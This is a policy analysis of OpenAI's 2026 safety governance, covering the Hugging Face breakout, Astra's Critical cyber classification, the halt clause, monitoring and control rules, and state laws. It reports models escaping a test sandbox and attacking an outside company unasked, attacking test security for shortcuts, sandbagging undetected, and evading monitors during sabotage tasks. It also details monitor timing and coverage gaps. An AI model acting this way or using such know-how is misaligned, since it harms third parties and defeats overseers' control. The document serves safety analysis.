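In July, some OpenAI models broke out of an isolated environment during an internal test of their hacking skills on ExploitGym's set of known flaws. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI explained in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it had reduced the models' safeguards to measure the full cyber risk, and that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

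These models arguably met the definition of Critical. The second way to meet it is to devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. The models had been told to solve test problems, and they chose an outside company as a target without being told to. They first had to get past controls that a leading AI company had built to contain them. The reduced safeguards don't weaken this argument, because OpenAI is supposed to judge a model's level by what it can do without safeguards.

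The argument depends on whether the targets were "hardened" and the attack "novel". OpenAI later removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges (access rights that stay active even when no one needs them), which suggests that its research environment was not especially well defended. If the models used familiar techniques against weak defences, the incident fits High better than Critical. The incident does not fit the first route to Critical, because two organisations are too few to count as "many" hardened systems.

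OpenAI did not change its classifications. On 7 August it repeated that it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High, and added that Astra, a model still in development, had not been involved in the incident. On 1 September it wrote that, according to retrospective tests, the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. This bears on whether a customer could have caused something similar, but not on the models' classification. It also offers little reassurance about OpenAI's own research, where testers often have to turn those safeguards down.

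The incident makes the July models' High classification harder to defend, though it does not prove that they were Critical. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule that level out. By the same standard, it could have treated the July models as Critical until it established how novel the attack was and how well defended the targets were.

### What OpenAI did about Astra on 7 August

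OpenAI did apply that standard to Astra. After several days of evaluations and expert assessments, it concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, and it announced this the next day. OpenAI listed several steps for developing the model safely:

- It was introducing stricter security for its more capable models, including isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, and stronger protection for model weights.
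- It was pausing internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.
- It had begun monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing. The monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and alert security staff who can interrupt it.
- It would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model.
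- It would recommend security controls to the outside testers who ran riskier evaluations.

OpenAI also increased its testing of the safeguards it would need for a release.

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a model that reaches Critical until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The April 2025 text contains no such standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but had not done so by August 2026.

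Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would "slow down" Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required, although the framework uses the word "halt".

### Did OpenAI follow the halt clause?

The table below refers to reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results.

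| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | Paused some research work after the Hugging Face incident, then paused certain RL training for two weeks |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical in Astra |
| 18 August | Reported that its largest planned RL run was still on hold, while some Astra training continued |
| 28 August | Restarted the large RL run |
| 1 September | Announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release |
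| 3 September | Released Astra |

In OpenAI's favour, the clause applies to a model that reaches Critical, and on 7 August OpenAI had found only that it could not rule this out. By the time it made the finding public, it had put new safety and security requirements in place for its largest training run. The clause also requires OpenAI only to specify the safeguards, not to finish building them. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI named new controls and stopped any work that did not meet them, so the work that continued, if any, was supposed to comply.

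A complete halt could also have delayed the safeguards. OpenAI needed to train Astra to refuse harmful requests and to test whether it did, and both count as development. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the new, more secure environments first.

One argument against OpenAI is that most people would take "halt further development" to mean that training stops. On 18 August OpenAI confirmed that some Astra training and evaluations were running, although a "significant number" of other workloads remained paused. By then it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements, but it was still gathering evidence of alignment before starting its largest run. If the standard was still unfinished in mid-August, the clause would have required the smaller Astra runs to stop as well.

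The argument about the trigger is also weaker than it looks. OpenAI applies its High safeguards when it cannot rule High out, and Critical calls for more caution. If only a formal finding can trigger the halt, OpenAI can also delay the finding until its safeguards are ready, so the halt would never take effect.

The two-week pause does not settle the question either. OpenAI linked it to the Hugging Face incident, and it covered only "certain" training. OpenAI gave no exact dates, so the pause may have ended before the Astra announcement.

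On balance, the case against OpenAI fits the clause's wording better. After 7 August, OpenAI served much of the clause's purpose by stopping the riskiest work until it met stricter controls. But some Astra activities had evidently been running under weaker controls while the model may already have been Critical. OpenAI could have avoided this by writing the Critical standard in advance, as it had expected to do.

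### The new rules for research

On 18 August OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". So far it has changed its working rules for research but not the definitions.

OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for any work that runs code written by a model. It has also tried to arrange its networks so that a model that breaks into one service must defeat another safeguard to reach the internet. It is investing in using its own models to attack these boundaries continuously, hoping to find weaknesses first. The strictest controls apply to Astra and to all cyber-related work.

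OpenAI previously focused its monitoring on frontier training runs and models its staff were using, and did not cover every run in which a model had tools. Under the new system, detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

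A model could therefore keep going for up to an hour after its behaviour first looked suspicious. An hour is short compared with the many hours a difficult exploit takes, but it is more than enough time to copy a stolen password. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

OpenAI applies this monitoring to all RL training and all evaluations with tools for models "of Sol capability or higher". Sol is rated High, which is below Critical. The Preparedness Framework requires security controls for High models during development, but leaves most other safeguards until release. OpenAI has therefore extended development safeguards to some High models, using Sol's capability as the cut-off instead of the Framework's definition of High or Critical.

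### Why OpenAI classified Astra as Critical

The most direct evidence came from tests in which Astra had to find and exploit unknown flaws in real software. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), experts gave the model a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools, and let it run up to 64 subagents at once. They could supervise it for safety and check its results, but could not suggest ideas or steer its research. These tests fit the definition's phrase "without human intervention" much better than VulnLMP, in which OpenAI had redirected GPT-5.5's work over time.

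Astra broke out of a widely used browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra started from an ordinary user's account and gained full control of a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers.

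Irregular's results were more mixed. Its testers saw Astra successfully exploit previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One flaw let an outsider read and change any data in a widely used database system. But the testers saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets. On Irregular's evidence alone, one could argue for leaving Astra at High.

OpenAI's published expert tests show success against one browser and one operating system, and it is generous to count these as "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI also pointed to two previously unknown flaws that Astra found and used during a benchmark. Given the uncertainty, OpenAI seems to have chosen caution, which is sensible when the alternative is to wait until a model has broken into many critical systems. That caution makes the decision to leave the July models at High look less consistent.

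### The conditions of Astra's release

The framework allows OpenAI to release a Critical model if its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation on this, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. Astra went on general release 27 days after OpenAI first announced that it might be Critical.

OpenAI planned for two dangers. A person might use Astra to attack others, or Astra might take harmful action that nobody had requested, as had happened in July. For the first danger, OpenAI considered scenarios such as a self-spreading attack on common software, the disruption of industrial controls, and a break-in to the international financial system costing billions of dollars.

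The tests below suggest that Astra behaved better than Sol, but also that monitors might have more trouble catching it if it misbehaved.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful cyber requests that used jailbreaks | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to attack security systems around a test instead of solving the task | 56% | 0% |
| Exploited flaws in software like that used in OpenAI's sandboxes | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
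| Followed an instruction restricting its written reasoning | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem it could solve without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

OpenAI based the second test on the Hugging Face incident. It took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added decoys that a model could attack as a shortcut. Astra attacked none of the decoys. On 9 September OpenAI updated the system card to stress that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings. The model may also behave better when it recognises a test.

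AISI, which ran the last two tests, found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. The monitors read the model's written reasoning, so they get less useful evidence if it can solve harder problems without writing anything or control what it writes. AISI had limited time with the model and did not test whether it actually evades monitors. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected when told to, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. This weakens one of the main safeguards OpenAI introduced on 7 August, although Astra was acting on instructions.

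When OpenAI released Astra, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work, with access through Daybreak Blue to follow. OpenAI also monitored Astra's use of tools for signs that the model was exceeding its instructions, and could pause or end the work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that this might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. ChatGPT and Codex users might be able to review a flagged action and continue, but a task run through the API would stop.

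The monitoring has gaps. OpenAI does not apply it to one of its developer interfaces, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. For some requests through another interface, the monitoring system can raise an alert but cannot pause the work automatically. The system runs alongside the model, so harm could occur before the system intervenes.

Four private organisations tried to jailbreak the release version and found nothing that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak. OpenAI's automated searches did find new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company added protections against them. The outside testers' result is better than AISI's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5, but they may have missed some weaknesses.

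### The September pause

From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. It had announced the pause on about 29 September, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026).

The incident was apparently much less serious than the one in July, but OpenAI had spent the summer tightening its network controls to prevent this kind of access. On 28 August it had judged those controls good enough to restart its largest training run. The pause was broader than the August measures because it covered evaluation as well as training and applied whether or not a workload met the new rules. This made it closer to the halt the framework describes, although it was prompted by a security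 failure rather than a new finding of Critical.

A pause in training does not reduce the risk from models that customers already have, and OpenAI kept developing its products during this one. It added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to Astra's system card on 22 September, and a week later it added Dots, always-on agents that run on Astra.

On 28 September OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments, used in aviation and nuclear power, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. OpenAI wrote that it should require documentation of this kind before continuing any frontier RL run, but called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because models gain unexpected abilities as they improve.

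The guidelines give individual executives more power to stop training than the Preparedness Framework does. Under the framework, SAG advises and the leadership decides. Under the guidelines, the senior people who review a safety case, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto a run. The Chinese financial journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, described several other proposals:

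- Someone from outside the training team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the safety case, and the team must respond to it.
- Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.
- If a new problem might invalidate a safety case, OpenAI starts a prepared plan for pausing every affected run.
- OpenAI publishes its findings after investigating a serious incident, and tells affected outsiders as soon as possible.

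The automatic stop would fix a weakness in the August system, which relied on staff to pause the work. The veto gives one worried executive real power, but it is harder to assess because the executives who hold it work for the company that wants to finish the run, and OpenAI has not published any case in which someone used it. OpenAI was still putting the recommendations into practice and expected to revise them.

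### The rules in early December 2026

*Managing frontier AI risk* sets out OpenAI's current safeguards for research, staff use, and release. Research models train without a live internet connection. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, the system stops the work automatically, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. Staff can also order a research job to stop, and the model's output must end within 35 seconds. OpenAI's strongest models continually test the barriers that contain research models. A model must pass a review before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

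EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that OpenAI now monitors most uses of its models, including all internal uses that involve tools. The company concluded from the July security incident that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models.

Two days earlier, OpenAI had announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from within the company.

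The definitions of High and Critical are still those of April 2025. OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed no new version of the Preparedness Framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November, and the November document is an account of OpenAI's practices, not a replacement for the framework. The rules now come from several documents:

| Situation | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Added since August 2026 |
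|---|---|---|
| Developing a High model | Security controls, mainly against theft | Training without internet access, and monitoring for models as capable as Sol |
| Releasing a High model | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | A review before release |
| Developing a Critical model | Safeguards during development, and a halt until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard | The strictest isolation, encrypted copies of the model, monitoring of all tool use, and alignment tests before staff can use it |
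| Releasing a Critical model | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | For Astra, monitoring for unauthorised actions and limits on advanced cyber work |

OpenAI has also kept its *Frontier Governance Framework* for its legal duties. OpenAI says that framework relies on specific thresholds of computing power, while the Preparedness Framework does not, so a model could fall under one before the other.

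The halt clause is still in the framework, but its meaning is less clear than it was in April. OpenAI could say that its new controls amount to the Critical standard for cybersecurity, so the clause would no longer stop development there. It has not added that standard to the framework. For biology, where no model is known to have triggered the clause, OpenAI still has to decide what the standard should be.

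### Has any model approached Critical in biology?

OpenAI does not appear to have classified any model as Critical in biology. It treated Astra as High, again as a precaution, and tested it for the design skills that a more dangerous model might have. Three of the four tests were new, and Astra crossed none of the warning levels. Where OpenAI tested both the ordinary model and a version trained not to refuse, the table gives the better result.

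| Test | Warning level | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking altered shells of a virus used in gene therapy by how well they package DNA | 0.600 | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| Predicting how small changes affect a human protein | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Predicting which mammals' cells certain bat coronaviruses can enter | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Predicting mutations as a virus and its bacterial host evolve (lower is better) | 9.40 | – | 12.58 |

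Astra came closest to the warning level on the first test, where it did no better than Sol. It improved most clearly on the second test but still fell well short of the warning level. These results suggest steady or slow progress in design, unlike the large jump in cybersecurity. OpenAI called the warning levels preliminary and based those for the three newest tests partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

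OpenAI also retired two of the design tests it had used for GPT-5.5. In the protein-binding test, some unfinished models had worked out from a label in the test software that only one of the five proteins was correct, a fact OpenAI had meant to hide. OpenAI treats all four current tests as signs of design skill. Its list of obstacles to Critical also includes coming up with the idea, getting help in the laboratory, managing the operation and automating the work. A model could improve at any of these without its scores on the four tests changing.

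SecureBio's own tests found some progress. Working from published papers, Astra's unrestricted version rebuilt specialised biological AI models that reached 83% of the originals' published performance, compared with 69% for Sol. Astra was also the first model SecureBio had tested that could design plausible proteins within the test's time and computing limits. In a test of evading DNA suppliers' checks on orders, it gave the first answer to receive full marks, though SecureBio's experts doubted that the answer was efficient or reliable enough to work in practice. These skills could help an expert, but none of the results shows that Astra would enable one to create a dangerous new pathogen.

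OpenAI has begun preparing for a model that might reach the Critical threshold. It is writing four scenarios for attacks at that level, and held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists to discuss the main obstacles and possible safeguards. It did not forecast when a model would reach the threshold. When it announced similar preparations for the High threshold in June 2025, it released the first model it treated as High four weeks later.

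## What binds OpenAI to its thresholds, and what did it ask of Congress?

OpenAI wrote the Preparedness Framework, decides what its words mean and can change them. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, OpenAI and other large American developers made a voluntary promise to world leaders to follow their own safety frameworks, as Gallagher recalls in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. A California law has backed that promise with fines since January 2026, but the law may not cover OpenAI's strictest rules.

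OpenAI amends the framework through the same process it uses for decisions about models. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can reject. The leaders whom a rule would constrain can therefore rewrite it, unless the board intervenes. OpenAI promises to review the framework at least once a year but need not revise it.

Any OpenAI employee can report a suspected violation, which the company promises to investigate, and can ask for a summary of a model's test results and SAG's advice. The framework gives people outside the company no way to bring a complaint.

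### When a rival has weaker safeguards

OpenAI also reserved the right to lower its safeguards because of what another company does. Suppose a rival releases a model at High or Critical without comparable protections. Someone whom ChatGPT refuses to help could then use the rival's model, so OpenAI's safeguards would prevent less harm than before. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may require less of itself in that area, on three conditions:

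- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

The first condition becomes easier to meet the worse the rival behaves, because a second poorly protected model adds little risk when one is already available. The third sets a minimum, but a low one if the rival has almost no safeguards. Two companies with the same clause could not keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other, since each would have to keep stronger safeguards than the other. But a rival with no such policy could keep lowering its standards, and OpenAI could lower its own almost as far.

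The clause could most obviously apply to the open-source models Altman worried about in April. If someone published a model that could help novices make known pathogens, its maker could not enforce safeguards on downloaded copies, which might allow OpenAI to relax its own protections. OpenAI is not known to have used the clause, and would have to announce it if it did.

Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions without OpenAI announcing it. Whenever SAG judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models, and the three conditions do not apply to that judgement.

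### What the state laws add

California's SB 53 was the first state law aimed at potentially catastrophic risks from advanced AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report certain safety incidents. It also bars them from making misleading statements about their compliance with the framework and protects employees who raise concerns.

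California's law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from one incident. Both figures are far below those in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so an attack could meet the state's definition without reaching the level of harm the Preparedness Framework is meant to prevent.

Legislators softened the bill before it passed. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the changes, which included:

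- cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million;
- exempting misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith;
- narrowing some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm;
- keeping risk assessments of internally used models from the public, with confidential summaries for the state's Office of Emergency Services.

SB 53 also creates no new liability for harm that AI causes, as the law firm Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains. Someone hurt in an AI-assisted attack would have to sue under existing law.

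A company can choose which document SB 53 applies to, and OpenAI states that its framework under the law is the *Frontier Governance Framework* of 28 May 2026. Tiers 2 and 3 of that document closely follow the Preparedness Framework's definitions of High and Critical for biology and cybersecurity, but it omits the rule that OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model. Development can continue if the remaining risk is within "acceptable levels", and OpenAI decides what those are. The halt rule is therefore probably not enforceable under SB 53. OpenAI also writes that the two frameworks "together describe" its practices, which could support the opposite view, but it named only one as its legal framework.

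One improvement in the newer document is that OpenAI must publish any material change to it, and the reasons for the change, within 30 days.

Anthropic had already divided its policies this way, with one document for legal compliance and a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. In the newsletter of the Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, Gallagher objected that Anthropic's detailed commitments had no legal force and its legally binding ones were vague, a criticism that now applies to OpenAI too.

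New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days to report an incident. New York can fine developers up to $1 million for a first violation.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, but the audits don't begin until 2028. An auditor could catch a company breaking its own rules, but Gallagher cautions that an audit achieves little if those rules are easy to meet.

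### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

Nobody has publicly tested SB 53 against OpenAI in court, but within weeks of the law taking effect, the Midas Project accused the company of breaking it with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI released that model on 5 February 2026 and treated it as High in cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) reported both sides of the dispute five days after the release, in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

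The dispute is about one line in the Preparedness Framework's table. For "large-scale internal deployment" of a model at the High level in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment that meet its High standard. A misaligned model works against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their research. The requirement applies to use inside OpenAI, not to public release, and has no further conditions.

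In the column beside it, OpenAI does mention a condition. It describes the danger of a model getting past the company's sandboxes and monitoring "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI uses that term for the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, enough for something like a major cyberattack.

In the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including SAG, had confirmed this. This interpretation makes practical sense, because a model that cannot act alone for long is unlikely to escape or sabotage anything.

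The Midas Project reads the requirement as written and argues that the safeguards were required because OpenAI treated the model as High. The group also argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks alone. If the rule was unclear, the group said, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which sponsored SB 53, said the text did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

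The framework's appendix supports the Midas Project's position. It lists five claims that OpenAI can make to show it has guarded against a misaligned model, and one is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", supported by tests of long-range autonomy. So the requirement still applies to a model that cannot act alone, and OpenAI can meet it by proving that the model cannot.

Another passage is less clear. In its table of Research Categories, OpenAI wrote beside long-range autonomy that it would require a "misalignment" safeguards report for any model at High or Critical in a tracked area. Taken literally, this would have covered every model OpenAI had treated as High in biology since July 2025. OpenAI may instead have meant that the requirement would begin once a model had long-range autonomy, which would support the company's reading.

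OpenAI's evidence that the model lacked autonomy was also thin. It acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests for this ability and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench. The other results in the system card are mixed:

- OpenAI wrote that the model's performance on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
- CAISI saw the model make new findings after tens of hours of work on difficult cyber tasks.
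- The model solved none of Irregular's long attack scenarios, which supports OpenAI's view.
- Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low rates of covert behaviour. But when told to sabotage another model, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 out of 1, up from 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Apollo noted that such gains may weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model cannot do.

OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but it did not apply the same caution to autonomy, where its tests were weaker.

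OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of its coding models for five months, but only after the fact. It conceded that this monitoring would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". If the requirement did apply, OpenAI had by its own account not met it.

OpenAI's legal obligations are less certain than the wording suggests. OpenAI did not publish the *Frontier Governance Framework* until May, and the Midas Project assumed that SB 53 made the Preparedness Framework binding in February. According to Nolan, OpenAI disputed what the text meant and said it was confident it had complied with the law.

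California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no ruling or fine has become public. The dispute resumed in July after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Fortune (2026) reported safety experts' concern that OpenAI might have crossed its own red lines, and mentioned the February dispute over the same safeguard. The July incident shows why OpenAI had listed a safeguard for models used inside the company, but it involved other models, so it does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy.

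OpenAI promised in February to make its meaning explicit in a future version of the framework. It was preparing a new version in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), but the disputed line was apparently still in the framework in early December.

### What OpenAI asked for

On 2 June, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, its blueprint for a federal law. OpenAI wrote that the pace of AI development should not be left to any one company, and asked Congress to make CAISI permanent and give it more money, freedom to pay competitive salaries and access to classified computers. Under the proposal, once CAISI was ready, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release.

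CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, perhaps because it lacked staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

If CAISI found that a new model could help experts create a dangerous pathogen and recommended keeping it from the public, OpenAI could publish the finding, explain why it disagreed and release the model anyway. The proposal would make such a release much more embarrassing, but OpenAI's leadership would still decide whether to go ahead, as it does under the Preparedness Framework.

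The Institute for Security and Technology concluded that the evaluation would bind companies only as far as CAISI had the capacity to carry it out. It also objected that OpenAI had left "severe risk" undefined. Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* that the document far exceeded his expectations, though he thought it understated the full problem.

OpenAI made its next major appeal on 9 September, after the Hugging Face incident and the release of Astra. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, urged Congress to pass mandatory national requirements before it adjourned. The post refers back to the June blueprint for the details, so OpenAI had asked for compulsory evaluation before release three months earlier. Other requests had changed:

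| Subject | June | September |
|---|---|---|
| Safety incidents | Report those involving deployed models | Also notify outsiders promptly if a model breaks into their systems during development or testing |
| Monitoring for misalignment | Periodic outside assessments of companies' internal monitoring | A legal duty on developers to monitor models and show that safeguards work |
| Pace of development | Give policymakers the information to judge it | Agree shared standards for when to slow or stop |
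| Biology | Invest in biodefence | Screen orders for synthetic DNA, under a California bill |
| State laws | Override them on frontier safety once a full federal law exists | Keep passing them until Congress acts |

The change on incidents matters most. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test, so the June proposal might not have required OpenAI to report it.

In his post, Lehane described an alignment evaluation that OpenAI had introduced for Astra before wider use by its own staff, but he did not explicitly ask Congress to require such evaluations of everyone. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) overstates his position by listing mandatory alignment evaluations before deployment among OpenAI's demands.

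OpenAI also endorsed four California bills, including some it had declined to support. Lehane said the company had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. Two concerned independent safety assessments and AI auditors, and a third dealt with children's use of chatbots.

The fourth, AB 1864, was the one about biological weapons. It would require companies that make DNA to order, and manufacturers of benchtop DNA synthesizers, to follow federal screening standards. Stanciuc reported that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed two of the four bills on 8 September, although Lehane's post the next day described all four as on their way to him. It is unclear whether AB 1864 was one of the two.

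AB 1864 addresses the danger Altman warned of in April better than most of the federal requests do. Someone who has downloaded an open model needs no permission from OpenAI but may still need to order DNA, and screening those orders could stop them whichever model they used. Lehane wanted the federal rules to cover only the few well-funded laboratories building the most capable systems, and wrote that frontier safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name". Such rules would leave out many of the open models Altman was worried about, at least until they reached the frontier.

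### What Congress and the White House did

The White House began 2026 with a different plan. On 20 March it recommended legislation to override state AI laws, but proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks, according to Gallagher.

On 2 June, the day OpenAI published its blueprint, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. According to a news report reposted by Simple News Channel (2026), the order set up voluntary evaluations led by the National Security Agency, whereas OpenAI wanted mandatory ones led by CAISI, a civilian body. The evaluations were for cybersecurity risks, so they did not address Altman's warning about biological weapons.

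OpenAI nevertheless called the order "an important step forward" in its blueprint. In July, Lehane wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) that the administration aimed to have standards, timelines and procedures for the cyber tests ready by early August. The government was already testing models without them. It had also decided which customers could use GPT-5.6 Sol during its June preview, which gave officials more influence over a release than OpenAI had proposed to give CAISI.

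Members of Congress from both parties wrote proposals for a national framework. Lehane singled out one by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and called many of the proposals' provisions thoughtful. In September the privacy association IAPP described autonomous cyberattacks as a main reason for Congress's interest in AI. Congress does not appear to have passed a frontier AI safety law by early December.

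Lawmakers and state officials also wrote to OpenAI directly. The leaders of the House cybersecurity subcommittee requested a briefing on the Hugging Face incident in August. On 4 August a group of state attorneys general criticised OpenAI in a letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), for failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated, and wrote that "it was not". Their complaint was about OpenAI's own conduct, while the April briefings had mostly been about what other people might do with AI.

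### Marketing, lobbying and the outside tests

A warning that a product could help bring down a power grid also advertises its capabilities. OpenAI had a commercial reason to issue such warnings in April, when it was raising money and signing up government users for GPT-5.4-Cyber.

Another charge is that OpenAI uses the warnings to get rules that suit it. Stanciuc argues that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. Fortune (2026) raised the possibility in August that tougher rules could become a "regulatory moat", protecting OpenAI from competitors who could not afford to comply. Strong safeguards are expensive, and OpenAI said its own new security standards had taken "substantial engineering work".

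Some of the June proposals fit this charge. OpenAI would get one national law in place of several state laws, a federal evaluation that could not stop a release, and permission to release a model if the evaluators were late. Other proposals fit it less well. Small companies would be exempt, although a start-up would face the costs once it built a frontier model. OpenAI also asked for annual audits and opposed blanket protection from liability. After July, it asked for a duty to notify victims, which would have applied to its own most embarrassing failure.

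The best reply to the marketing charge is that people outside OpenAI found many of the same abilities. Two months before Altman's interview, CAISI's specialists used GPT-5.3-Codex to find previously unknown bugs in open-source and commercial software. The British AI Security Institute published its own results on GPT-5.5, including completed attacks on a simulated company network. Both are government bodies with no product to sell. In July, OpenAI's models broke into another company's real systems, which OpenAI would not have chosen as a way to promote them.

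This reply is stronger for cyberattacks than for biology. Outside testers found that GPT-5.5 knew more than most experts about laboratory problems, but CAISI saw no broad increase over GPT-5 in how much it helped biology experts. No public test showed a model enabling anyone to create a new pathogen. The tests also cannot confirm Altman's view that a world-shaking cyberattack was possible within the year, because they measure what models can do, and such an attack also depends on attackers and defenders.
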